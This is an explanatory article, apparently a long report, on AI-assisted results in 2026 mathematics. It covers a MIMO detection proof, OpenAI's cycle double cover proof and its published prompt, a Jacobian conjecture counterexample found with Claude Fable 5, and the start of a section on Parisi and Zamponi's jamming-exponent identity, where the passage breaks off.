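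Recent finite-size work might close this gap, including a 2025 result by Zhigang Bao and colleagues that describes AMP's individual coordinates. Someone would still have to adapt that result to an SNR that grows with N, and GPT-5.6's unpublished AMP proof would have needed a similar step.

The comments also led Papailiopoulos to compare his problem with ℤ₂ synchronisation, where the goal is also to recover a list of unknown signs. The data in synchronisation are noisy products of pairs of signs, whereas each MIMO measurement mixes all N signs. Researchers had already proved that fast algorithms can reach the exact-recovery threshold in synchronisation. Those proofs do not apply to MIMO because the data are too different, but they made a positive answer for MIMO less surprising.

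The physicists' objection to the word "stumped" is therefore a good one. Anyone who knew this literature could have guessed the threshold, and probably would have guessed that a fast algorithm reaches it. The objection is weaker against the theorem, because a correct guess about the average error leaves the hardest part of the proof undone. Still, an AMP specialist might have been able to prove exact recovery years ago with a determined effort. Papailiopoulos himself says that few people were still working on the question.

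### Earlier claims to match ML detection

Several earlier papers on detection appear, from their titles or theorems, to have got there first.

The closest earlier work is the 2008 analysis of bit flipping by Mohammed, Chockalingam and Rajan, which has the weak step described above. According to Papailiopoulos, their first theorem concerns a candidate message fixed in advance, and their second replaces that message with the search's own output without a bound that covers all possible outputs at once.

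If someone repaired that step within the 2008 setting, the theorem would show that bit flipping matches ML detection's error rate at a fixed SNR, which still falls short of exact recovery. It would also leave open how many flips the search needs. The 2026 proof supplies the missing bound and a limit on the number of flips, at an SNR that grows with N.

Mihailo Stojnic's 2019 paper on "controlled loosening-up" claims "exact MIMO ML in polynomial time" in its title. According to Papailiopoulos, it analyses the share of wrong bits at a fixed SNR and the behaviour of individual iterations. Stojnic also reported that the method needed few iterations in experiments. That is useful evidence that it is fast in practice, but a polynomial-time theorem needs a limit on the total number of iterations for every large N. Papailiopoulos found no such limit for exact recovery in Stojnic's work, and no guarantee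 for a growing SNR.

In *Achieving Maximum-likelihood Detection Performance with Square-order Complexity...*, Liu, Ma and Tafazolli (2023) studied large systems with nearly equal numbers of antennas at the two ends. Their detector builds on the Jacobi iteration, an old method for solving a system of equations that updates each unknown while holding the others fixed. They added a projection step, which moves the guesses back to permitted values, and a specially chosen starting point. The amount of computation grows as N², compared with N³ for LMMSE. They report, from theory and simulation, that the detector matches ML detection even when the numbers of antennas are equal, and their formula for the symbol error rate closely fits the simulations.

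Papailiopoulos objects that their analysis sets aside how the iteration moves from one step to the next. A key derivation also simplifies the problem to one error going in and one coming out, whereas a first guess for a large system contains many errors that can affect one another. Like Stojnic's method, the analysis concerns a fixed SNR and gives no limit on the total number of iterations. Their detector may well be the better choice for a real system, since it needs less computation and its designers tested it.

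Huikang Liu and colleagues proved in 2017 that one earlier detector, the generalised power method, achieves exact recovery in a finite number of iterations. Their theorem requires the ratio of received numbers to unknown symbols to be at least 20/β², with β below 1/4, which means more than 320 receiving antennas for every transmitting antenna. The problem is much easier with so many measurements per bit than in the square system, where the ratio is 1.

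Existing results on regression don't cover the square problem. Replacing each −1 with a 0 turns the detection of a balanced message into a regression problem in which exactly half of the N possible factors matter. Chao Gao and Anderson Zhang's 2022 theorem on an iterative method requires that share to stay below one half, and the measurements to far outnumber the relevant factors. A 2021 method by David Gamarnik and colleagues can handle dense problems, but with N measurements its proof works only if the noise is exponentially small. In the same units, the noise in a 1,000-bit MIMO problem at the ML threshold has a standard deviation of about 8.5.

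### What Papailiopoulos claims

Near the end of his paper, Papailiopoulos lists what he does not claim as new:

- the channel model, or its interpretations as a code, a shared phone channel or a regression problem
- a statistic that links the model to a family of random-matrix problems
- the prediction of the threshold scale from AMP and the replica method
- the general plan of making a rough first guess and then cleaning it up, which researchers had already used to find communities in networks and to fill in missing entries of matrices
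- local search itself, including bit flipping

He also credits earlier authors with showing that ML detection succeeds above 2 log N.

He claims that, to his knowledge, no earlier published theorem for this model gives a polynomial-time detector whose chance of getting even one bit wrong vanishes for every message and every SNR from 2 log N upwards. The nearest theorem, Hu and Lu's for the box relaxation, requires an SNR of 4 log N.

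The result matters to theorists because many detection problems seem to have a computational–statistical gap, a range of SNRs in which the data determine the answer but no known fast algorithm can find it. Papailiopoulos shows that exact recovery in the square Gaussian model has no such gap to first order. Work in physics had already suggested this for the average error, and there was no particular reason to expect exact recovery to behave differently, but apparent gaps are common enough that the proof is worth having.

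The headline's figure of 25 years is less accurate. It goes back to 2001, when Hassibi and Vikalo's analysis of the sphere decoder, an older method, raised the hope that exact ML detection might require little computation. The question that Papailiopoulos answered depends on knowing where ML detection starts to work, and the 2 log N scale for that dates from 2009, so the question in this form is about 17 years old. Verdú's hardness result for arbitrary channels, which is older than either, still stands. A more accurate headline would say that AI models had proved a long-expected result about a standard random model of MIMO detection.

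### What changes for real equipment

The University of Wisconsin-Madison summary describes MIMO as a technology widely used in mobile networks. The proof left the detector unchanged, so it does not by itself improve phones. It could give engineers a reason to choose this detector over another if their systems resembled the model, but their systems differ from it in several respects.

Coding makes the biggest difference. By the standard capacity formula for a large square Gaussian channel, a code that can use symbols other than ±1 can in principle carry one bit per antenna reliably at an SNR of about 5, however many antennas there are. Uncoded bits need an SNR of roughly 13.8 with 1,000 antennas and 27.6 with a million. A designer who wants every bit to arrive correctly would therefore work on the code before trying to send an uncoded message without errors.

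A decoder also works better with information about how reliable each bit is, but the two-step detector returns only signs. Even perfect ML detection isn't ideal here. TU Berlin's *The MIMO Detection Problem* notes that ML detection minimises the chance of an error anywhere in the message, not the errors in individual bits. Suppose the received signal leaves three candidates: (+1, +1) with probability 0.4, and (−1, +1) and (−1, −1) with probability 0.3 each. ML detection picks (+1, +1), although the first bit is −1 with probability 0.6. A detector that gave the decoder this probability would be more useful.

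The theorem also covers only symbols of +1 and −1 on a channel of real numbers. Radio signals have a phase as well as an amplitude, so engineers describe the channel with complex numbers. Splitting these into real and imaginary parts gives a table whose entries repeat in a pattern, but the proof requires all entries to be independent. Modern systems also often use larger sets of symbols, such as 64-QAM, which has eight levels in each of the two parts. For the same average power, the squared distance between neighbouring levels is 1/21 of the distance with ±1. Counting neighbours as before would suggest a threshold about 13 dB higher, and the detector would have to choose whether to move up or down a level instead of just flipping a bit.

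Most equipment also has too few antennas for a theorem about large N to help much, and near-ML detection with little computation doesn't depend on the new theorem at these sizes. Vijayan (2026), in *Near-Optimal Low-Complexity MIMO Detection via Structured Reduced-Search Enumeration*, treats eight antennas at each end as the top of the practical range. In his simulations, searching a short list of candidates came close to full ML detection at that size. The list contains eight times as many candidates as there are possible symbols, so with 64-QAM it would have 512 entries, while an exhaustive search would have to try 64⁸, or about 280 trillion.

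Much larger arrays are closer to the theorem's limit, but their channels may fit its model less well. Liu, Ma and Tafazolli point out that conditions can vary across a very large array, which makes the channel harder to invert than a uniformly random one. The proof relies on uniform randomness to show that the first guess is accurate and to bound the bit flipping, so it gives no guarantee for such an array. When a base station has many more antennas than users, the system isn't square either, and simple linear detection often works well alone.

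Finally, the detector assumes that the receiver knows H exactly. A real receiver estimates H, usually from known pilot signals, and the estimation error acts as noise. If the error makes up 10% of the channel's variance, then 10% of the signal's power becomes noise. Raising the transmit power increases this noise along with the useful signal, so the effective SNR cannot exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9, which is below 2 log N for any message longer than about 90 bits. Exact recovery would therefore remain possible only if the estimate improved as N grew. A receiver could instead estimate the channel and the message together, but TU Berlin calls that "a different beast entirely", and Theorem 2.1 does not cover it.

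## The cycle double cover conjecture: GPT-5.6 Sol and a company's prompt

About a month before Papailiopoulos announced his proof, OpenAI used a version of the same model on a much more famous problem, the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. The company timed the proof to coincide with the full public release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 July 2026, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

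### Covering every edge twice

A graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). A cycle is a loop along the edges that returns to its start without visiting any other vertex twice. A cycle double cover is a collection of cycles that together use every edge exactly twice.

A graph with four vertices, numbered 1 to 4, and an edge between every pair has six edges and four triangles: 123, 124, 134 and 234. Each edge lies in exactly two triangles (edge 12 is in 123 and 124), so the four triangles form a cycle double cover. The graph's only other cycle double cover consists of the three cycles that pass through all four vertices, since each edge lies in exactly two of them.

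A graph can't have a cycle double cover if it has a bridge, which is an edge whose removal would cut off one part of the graph from the rest. No cycle can cross a bridge because there is no other way back. The conjecture is that every bridgeless graph has a cycle double cover.

The conjecture is easy to prove for graphs that can be drawn on paper without crossing edges. In the simplest case, the boundaries of the regions, including the outer one, form the cover. Graphs that need crossings are harder. George Szekeres proved the conjecture for those that have three edges at every vertex and whose edges can be coloured with three colours so that no two edges of the same colour meet. Brian Alspach, Luis Goddyn and Cun-Quan Zhang later proved it for every bridgeless graph that doesn't contain a version of the Petersen graph, which has ten vertices.

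There were also failed attempts at the whole problem. In *Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, Clarke (2014) tried to build a cover by adding one edge at a time, but withdrew the paper three months later.

Most news reports said the conjecture was 50 years old, counting from its publication in the 1970s. Zhang (2026) argues in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* that it is at least 80 years old. He reproduces a 1987 letter in which the graph theorist W. T. Tutte calls the conjecture "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". Tutte doesn't date those conversations and mentions only that he had proved special cases in a 1948 paper, so 80 years is plausible but the letter doesn't establish it.

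### How the proof works

The argument in OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* takes about two pages. It starts with a standard reduction to graphs with exactly three edges at each vertex.

In the 1970s, P. A. Kilpatrick and François Jaeger independently proved that the edges of any bridgeless graph can carry three-bit labels, none of them 000, that add up to 000 at every vertex. The addition is bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. In the four-vertex graph, for example, edges 12 and 34 can carry 001, edges 13 and 24 can carry 010, and edges 14 and 23 can carry 011. Every vertex then has one edge with each label, and 001 + 010 + 011 = 000.

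The proof replaces each edge's label with a pair of three-bit strings, chosen so that at each vertex any given string appears in two of the three pairs or in none. The edges that share a given string therefore form separate cycles. Each edge has two strings, so it belongs to exactly two cycles, as a double cover requires.

Each edge at a vertex gets a pair made of the labels of the other two edges there. At vertex 1, edge 12 gets {010, 011}. The rule still works if we add the same string, a "shift", to every string in the pairs at that vertex. The difficulty is that the two ends of an edge may give it different pairs.

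In the four-vertex graph, the ends agree if every shift is 000, which gives the cover with three loops. They also agree if the shifts at vertices 1 to 4 are 000, 001, 010 and 011, which gives the four triangles. But if vertex 2 has the shift 001 and the others have 000, edge 23 gets {000, 011} at one end and {001, 010} at the other, so these shifts don't give a cover.

The remaining question is whether suitable shifts always exist. The two strings in an edge's pair differ by that edge's label, so the pairs at its two ends can match in only two ways, straight or swapped. One extra bit per edge records which. Requiring the pairs to match on every edge then gives a system of linear equations in bits, three for each edge. For the four-vertex graph, there are 18 equations and 18 unknown bits. Having as many unknowns as equations doesn't guarantee a solution, because some equations may contradict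 others.

A system of this kind has no solution only if some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. Suppose we choose some equations whose unknowns all cancel when added, and mark every edge that supplied at least one of these equations. The proof shows that each vertex contributes 1 to the right-hand side if an odd number of marked edges meet there, and 0 otherwise. Adding up over the vertices counts every marked edge twice, once at each end, so the total is even. The chosen equations therefore add up to 0 = 0, and the system always has a solution.

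The count at each vertex depends on the labels having only three bits. *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (Hušek and Šámal, 2026) shows that with five-bit labels, the same equations are solvable for every labelling only if the graph can be drawn without crossings.

There are eight three-bit strings, so the proof produces at most eight sets of edges. Scientific American reported this as "no more than eight well-chosen loops", which is wrong because one set can contain many separate loops. For example, if every pair of ten vertices is joined, nine edges meet at each vertex, and the cover uses each edge twice. Each cycle through a vertex accounts for two of those 18 uses, so the cover needs at least nine cycles.

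### How much of the idea was new

Turning labels into covers goes back to Tutte's work in the 1940s. Hušek and Šámal say the "key novelty" is adding a right-hand side to the equations. For the three-colourable graphs that Szekeres handled, one can make the right-hand side zero, so setting all the unknowns to zero solves the equations. In general this isn't possible, and the counting argument is needed to show that a solution exists.

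The mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof short and elementary, and thought someone could have found it in the 1980s, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. He traced its main ideas to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger and criticised OpenAI for not citing it. That paper proved that every bridgeless graph has seven sets of cycles that together cover each edge exactly four times. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) proves this result starting from the same three-bit labels.

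Bloom suspected that the model had read the earlier work, since models usually begin by searching for related papers. This is possible, because OpenAI allowed it to search for background and standard theorems. The references don't show whether the model read it, since they include Jaeger's and Kilpatrick's work on the labels but not the 1983 paper.

Bloom also guessed that people had missed the proof because a mathematician might try the natural labelling, find that the equations don't work out, and give up on an approach that seemed too easy anyway. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that a problem's reputation for difficulty can discourage people from working on it. Both explanations are plausible, and OpenAI wrote its prompt as if it had both in mind.

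### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI published its full instructions in *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. After defining the terms, they tell the model to assume that a complete proof exists. They rule out partial results, special cases and explanations of why the problem is hard. They also tell the model not to search for a solution to the conjecture or answer that it is open.

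Most of the prompt is about organising the search. The model could run up to 64 agents at once (copies working on separate parts of the job). It was instructed to start them on very different approaches and keep a register of the ideas behind them. To keep the agents from all pursuing the same idea, it was instructed not to tell most of them which approach currently looked best. If an approach came to depend on a missing step as hard as the conjecture itself, the model had to mark it as blocked until someone proposed a new mechanism.

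Other agents had to try to find errors in every candidate proof. OpenAI listed mistakes for them to look for, such as a loop that repeats an edge and so isn't a cycle, a simplification that creates a bridge, and a step that implicitly assumes the conjecture in another form. These checks were especially important because OpenAI had told the model to assume that the conjecture was true, which would have pushed it towards a wrong proof if the conjecture had been false.

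In the best-known line of the prompt, OpenAI tells the model to spend "at least 8 hours" on the problem before "even thinking of returning or giving up". But the model took just under an hour with 64 agents, The Decoder reports. One successful run can't show whether the line helped. That would take repeated runs with and without it.

The prompt contains no outline of the proof, but its long list of possible approaches includes "flow formulations" (flows are the technical name for the three-bit labels). Whoever wrote the list of mistakes knew the problem well, and people at OpenAI chose the problem and decided to release the result. The paper names no human author. It attributes the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the version that ran the agents, and the write-up to GPT-5.6 Sol working in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

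OpenAI has not made clear how many other problems it tried in the same way, or how many runs this one took. Bloom pointed out that companies attack many open problems at once and report only the successes.

### Who checked it

OpenAI released a Lean version along with the proof. The graph theorist Johannes Carmesin made another with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur, and Krystal Guo formalised the core argument separately. Carmesin writes at the start of *The cycle double cover theorem* that "the proof is correct".

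The statement is also much easier to check in Lean than the MIMO theorem. It involves only finite graphs and the requirement that cycles cover each edge exactly twice, with no probabilities, limits or running times.

Mathematicians also read the proof, and several rewrote it. In *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, dated 20 July, Geelen (2026) gave a version of about three pages, written to clarify the argument for himself. Oum wrote a longer one for advanced undergraduates. He removed an arbitrary choice at each vertex from OpenAI's version and replaced its dual vector spaces with a basic fact about matrices. Hušek and Šámal reinterpreted the equations in terms of drawings on surfaces. Each of them had to understand why the argument works to rewrite it in a different form, so these versions are good evidence that the proof is correct, alongside the Lean proofs.

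### What followed

Some consequences followed immediately because earlier mathematicians had proved them assuming that a cover exists. Oum lists one about graphs with n vertices and three edges at each vertex. If such a graph has no repeated edges and stays connected when any one vertex is removed, it has a double cover with at most n/2 cycles. The only exception is the four-vertex graph from the start of this section, which needs three cycles.

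Hušek and Šámal used OpenAI's equations to count covers. They proved that every three-colourable graph of this kind with n vertices has at least 2^(n/2 − 1) covers. For four vertices this bound is two, which equals the number found above.

A stronger conjecture, that five sets of cycles are always enough instead of eight, is still open. So is the strong embedding conjecture, that every graph that stays connected when any one vertex is removed can be drawn on some surface without crossings, with a cycle around every region.

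Outside OpenAI, Ulyanov (2026) adapted the prompt for GPT-5.6 Pro in *Graph Puzzles III.1* and obtained a proof of Sabidussi's compatibility conjecture, a related problem. The theorem concerns graphs in which at least four edges meet at each vertex. Given a closed tour that uses every edge once, one can divide the edges into cycles so that no cycle contains two edges that are consecutive in the tour. Ulyanov needed two iterations of the prompt and a couple of additional hints, and he has formalised the result in Lean. His success suggests that OpenAI's approach can work on more than one problem, although the hints make it hard to tell how much the prompt contributed.

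### A famous target and a neglected one

OpenAI chose the decades-old cycle double cover problem for a model launch, while Papailiopoulos returned to a question from his time as a PhD student. In both cases, AI models found the proof and wrote the first full text. Papailiopoulos put his name on the paper only once he could follow the argument, whereas OpenAI published its paper under the company's name and let specialists work out the explanation afterwards.

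They did so within weeks because many of them had cared about the conjecture for years and the proof was only two pages long. The MIMO proof is far longer and its question is less popular, so most of the checking fell to Papailiopoulos. A researcher who uses a model on an obscure problem can't count on volunteers to rewrite and formalise the result.

However, OpenAI disclosed more about its method than Papailiopoulos, whose prompts are not public. Anyone can read OpenAI's prompt and try it on another problem, as Ulyanov did.

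## The Jacobian conjecture: a counterexample found with Claude Fable

Nine days after OpenAI released its cycle double cover proof, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on X. It consists of three polynomials and disproves the conjecture in three or more dimensions. Alpöge found it with Claude Fable 5, one of the two models used for the MIMO proof. The MIMO proof is about 35 pages long, but a patient reader can check the counterexample on one sheet of paper.

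### When a map can be undone

A polynomial map takes a list of n numbers and returns another list of n numbers, using only addition and multiplication. For example:

(x, y) → (x + y², y)

This map sends (1, 3) to (10, 3). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes the map, so its inverse is (p, q) → (p − q², q), which is also a polynomial map.

The Jacobian matrix of a map contains its partial derivatives, with one row for each output and one column for each input. Here the rows are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 · 1 − 2y · 0 = 1 at every point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is locally invertible there, meaning that different inputs close to the point give different outputs.

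The Jacobian conjecture is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant has a polynomial inverse. Over the complex numbers, a polynomial that is never zero must be constant, so Terence Tao restates the conjecture in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) as the claim that every polynomial map invertible near every point is invertible as a whole.

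With one variable this is easy, because a polynomial with a constant, non-zero derivative is a straight line. Without the restriction to polynomials it is false. The map

(x, y) → (√2 · e^(x/2) · cos(y · e^(−x)), √2 · e^(x/2) · sin(y · e^(−x)))

has determinant 1 everywhere, yet sends both (0, 0) and (0, 2π) to (√2, 0).

Ludwig Kraus stated the two-variable case in 1884, with a flawed proof, and Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the general question in 1939. Stephen Smale included the conjecture in his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Several specialists suspected it might hold for two variables and fail for more, but nobody had a counterexample.

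### Checking the example by hand

Alpöge's map sends (x, y, z) to three outputs:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0).

Checking the collision takes only arithmetic. At the second point, xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, F₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

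A symmetry shortens the determinant calculation, even though all nine entries of the matrix are polynomials. Multiplying x by a number k, dividing y by k and dividing z by k² multiplies the three outputs by 1/k², 1/k and k. The input factors and the output factors have the same product, 1/k², so the determinant is the same at the old and new points. Taking k = 1/x moves any point with x ≠ 0 to one with x = 1, so it is enough to check the determinant at x = 1, and continuity extends the result to x = 0.

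At x = 1, write u = 1 + y and v = 3uz + 9u² − 15u + 2. From the first column of the Jacobian matrix, subtract y times the second column and 2z times the third. Then add u³ times the third row to the first row, and 3u² times the third row to the second. None of these steps changes the determinant, and the rows become:

(−u(uv + 2), uv + 1, 0)

(−2(uv + 1), 2v, 0)

(2 − 3y − z, −3, −1)

The determinant is now −1 times that of the top-left two-by-two block, or

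−[2(uv + 1)² − 2uv(uv + 2)] = −2

because (uv + 1)² = uv(uv + 2) + 1.

The same map disproves the conjecture in every higher dimension, since adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged affects neither the determinant nor the collision. The two-variable case is still open.

### Three ways to factor a cubic

Tao calls the verification "extremely quick" but writes that the formula, presented this way, looks like a massive miracle. He explains most of the miracle by factoring polynomials.

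Multiplying a linear expression, as + bt, by a quadratic one, cs² + dst + et², gives a cubic in s and t. A typical cubic has three different linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear expression, with the other two making up the quadratic. Three different pairs therefore have the same product.

A small change in the pair, though, moves the roots of the cubic only slightly, so if the linear factor and the quadratic have no common root, one can still tell which root came from the linear factor. Multiplication is then invertible locally but not globally, as a counterexample must be.

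It remains to get the number of dimensions right. The pair has five coefficients, and Tao imposes two conditions on them:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1

ad + bc = 1

The left side of the first equation is the resultant, which is zero exactly when the two factors share a root. Setting it to 1 rules out a shared root and removes the trivial ambiguity of multiplying one factor by a constant and dividing the other by it. The second equation fixes the s²t coefficient of the product.

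Five unknowns and two equations leave a three-dimensional set of pairs. Polynomial formulas convert this set into ordinary three-dimensional space and back, though it could easily have been a curved shape that polynomials cannot flatten. Tao writes that he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why the conversion is possible. In the new coordinates, multiplication becomes Alpöge's map, apart from trivial rescaling.

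The three colliding points are the three ways to factor the cubic s²t − t³/4:

| Input | Linear factor | Quadratic factor |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

### Why brute force would probably have failed

A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has 120 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 360. The map's Jacobian determinant can have degree 18, and 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero for it to be constant. (Tao's post gives 1,299 because of an arithmetic slip.) With so many more equations than unknowns, one wouldn't expect a solution without some special reason. Invertible maps do solve the equations, but a counterexample has to be a map that isn't invertible.

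Trying candidates blindly is hopeless too. Even if each of the 360 coefficients could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10^172 maps to test, and Alpöge's map would not be among them because one of its coefficients is 12.

Starting with the right structure makes the search for a counterexample far smaller. Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, describes such a search in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). He starts from the factorization F₃ = x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No polynomial map with a polynomial inverse can have an output that factors like this, because substituting the inverse into that output would write a single variable as a product of two non-constant polynomials, which is impossible.

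Van den Essen therefore looked for a map whose third output was x + x²y + x³z, the simplest candidate of this kind he could think of. He assumed that the other two outputs were linear in z and kept making the simplest choice available. This left only three unknown numbers, and requiring a constant determinant fixed them. The result was Alpöge's map with its coordinates rescaled.

His derivation needs no advanced mathematics, so someone could have found the example decades ago. However, he already had Alpöge's F₃, which has the same three terms as his starting polynomial. He had first thought of an even simpler polynomial, x + x²y, but assumed that extending it to a three-dimensional counterexample was too much to hope for. His finished map showed, after a change of coordinates, that this polynomial can be extended too.

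### Who did what

Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, suggested the problem to Alpöge. In his announcement, which Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces, Alpöge thanked Mathew for asking about it and "my other close friend fable" for working during the football World Cup final.

It is not clear how the model found the map. Alpöge has not published a transcript, and he did not respond to questions from Fortune. Anthropic's only disclosure is a footnote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), an August post about a different result. For that result, a staff member who is not a mathematician sent an unreleased version of Claude messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". According to the footnote, a prompt with "similar encouragement" helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture. Alpöge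 is an expert, so he could also have given mathematical hints, but there is no evidence either way.

Nobody wrote a paper before the announcement. Alpöge's post contained little besides the formula, and other people wrote the explanations. Andy Jiang, a postdoctoral researcher at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, announced a geometric version the next day and credited it to "GPT". Tao posted a day after that, and used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations.

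Independent mathematicians checked the result almost at once. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that someone had verified it in Lean, a proof-checking program, by the time he woke up the next morning. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) separately verifies it in Isabelle, another such program. That verification, dated 21 July, covers the partial derivatives, the determinant, the collision and the extension to higher dimensions.

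Credit for the ideas is less settled. Adrian Vasiu, Alexander Borisov and Ofer Gabber had written a draft on related questions, dated January 2025. Their paper *On endomorphisms of affine spaces and the Jacobian problem* (2026) discusses an AI-generated paper about a counterexample, posted on ulam.ai the day after Alpöge's announcement. Vasiu asserted that the AI-generated paper borrowed notation and concepts from their draft, and suggested that AI models had trained on the draft. Outsiders can't test this without access to the training data. Alpöge later said the three deserve credit for foundational work to the extent that it came close to the result.

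### Checking first, understanding later

The Jacobian conjecture is a claim about every polynomial map, so a single counterexample disproves it. Anyone with the formula can confirm the counterexample, even if the prompt stays secret and the model's reasoning was wrong.

The MIMO theorem covers every large N and allows rare failures, so neither testing a million channels nor finding a single failure would settle it. Someone has to read the proof. The cycle double cover conjecture was true, so it also needed a general proof. If it had been false, one bridgeless graph without a cover would have disproved it, and a computer could have confirmed that counterexample by trying every collection of cycles.

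The difference also affects how a model can search. It can calculate the determinant of a candidate counterexample exactly and discard the candidate if the determinant isn't constant. No wrong candidate passes, so many failed attempts don't make the successful one less trustworthy. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had no comparable test for their MIMO proofs, so they had to look for gaps in an argument, which a reviewer can miss.

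Buzzard told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof, because language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. The MIMO proof is much shorter, yet GPT-5.6 found gaps in Fable 5's first version. By the end of August, Claude had written its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which would have rejected such filler.

Papailiopoulos had to understand the MIMO argument before he could vouch for it, but people could check the Jacobian example and accept it without an explanation. Many mathematicians wanted one anyway. "One can check out that it's correct," Mathew told Roytburg, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University was more dismissive. Smithsonian Magazine quotes him as saying that the example mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials", and that people want to learn something from an answer.

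Blumberg's complaint was fair when there was only the formula, but the explanations soon led to new mathematics. On 23 July, David Speyer showed that one can build the map from the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, extended this idea to produce examples in every dimension above two. In these examples, the number of inputs that share a typical output can be as large as one likes.

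The counterexample also disproved other conjectures, including the Gaussian moments conjecture, a statement about averages of powers of polynomials that was already known to imply the Jacobian conjecture. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) gives explicit counterexamples. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found one with four variables after being told that the Jacobian conjecture was false, and Fable 5 then found one with three.

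Earlier work has ruled out two-variable counterexamples up to degree 104. A computer could confirm one of higher degree, if one exists, as it confirmed Alpöge's. Proving the conjecture for two variables would require an argument that covers every map, and checking that argument could take as much work as checking the MIMO theorem did.

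## A Nobel laureate's decade-old calculation and Claude

Two months before Papailiopoulos announced his proof, two physicists at Sapienza University of Rome used Claude to settle a question they had left open in 2014. Giorgio Parisi, who received half of the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Francesco Zamponi had found that two numbers in their theory of densely packed spheres always added up to 1, but they could not prove it. They present the proof in *A proof of an identity for the critical exponents of jamming* (Parisi and Zamponi, 2026) and credit most of it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

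### Two numbers that add up to one

Physics World's *AI model helps physics Nobel laureate out of a decade-old mathematical jam*, published on 7 August 2026, explains the physics with a box of tennis balls floating in zero gravity. A few balls can move freely. As more go in, each has less room, and at a critical density the balls all hold one another in place. If this happens quickly, they lock into a disordered arrangement instead of neat layers, a process physicists call jamming.

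Several quantities follow power laws near the jamming point, and the theory predicts their exponents:

| Exponent | What it describes | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|
| α | Pairs of balls that almost touch: gaps of size s become more common like s^(−α) as s shrinks | 0.41269 |
| θ | Weak contacts: small forces of size F become rarer like F^θ as F shrinks | 0.42311 |
| κ | Rattling: a ball's mean squared movement shrinks like p^(−κ) as the pressure p rises | 1.41574 |

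If each ball rattled independently in a cage formed by its neighbours, κ would be 2, according to *Fractal free energy landscapes in structural glasses* (2014). Increasing the pressure tenfold would then reduce the mean squared movement by a factor of 100. With the predicted κ, the factor is only 26, a sign that the balls move together.

Parisi and Zamponi calculated these values in 2014 with Patrick Charbonneau, Jorge Kurchan and Pierfrancesco Urbani. They worked with spheres in infinitely many dimensions, where the replica method gives equations for the exponents. They used a form of the method that Parisi had developed around 1980 for disordered magnets. The exponents vary very little with the number of dimensions, so the calculated values are also relevant to three-dimensional packings.

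The equations produce three numbers, a = 0.29213, b = 0.70787 and c = 0.41574, which give the exponents in the table:

α = a/b, θ = (c − a)/(b − c), κ = 1 + c

The 2014 team proved that b = (1 + c)/2. They also noticed that a + b = 1 to every decimal place they calculated, but they had no proof.

In a rival theory, Matthieu Wyart and colleagues assumed that the network of contacts in a jammed packing is only just strong enough to stay rigid, and derived α = 1/(2 + θ). The values above fit this formula, since 1/2.42311 = 0.41269. But in Parisi and Zamponi's theory, the formula follows only if a + b = 1. Proving this relation would therefore show that two very different starting points lead to the same law.

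In *Universality of the SAT-UNSAT (jamming) threshold in non-convex continuous constraint satisfaction problems* (2017), Parisi, Zamponi and others gave an indirect argument for the relation a + b = 1. They studied the perceptron, a simple neural-network model that jams when it has too many examples to classify. They calculated in two ways how a pressure-like quantity behaves near jamming, and the answers agreed only if a = 1 − κ/2, which is an equivalent form of the relation. *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* (Lee, 2026) therefore quotes a press statement that goes a little too far in saying that no one could explain why the relation was true. The 2017 paper also stated that a proof directly from the equations for the exponents must be possible in principle, but that proof was still missing in 2026, when Parisi and Zamponi turned to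 Claude. Their new paper does not cite the 2017 argument.

### The function that Claude chose

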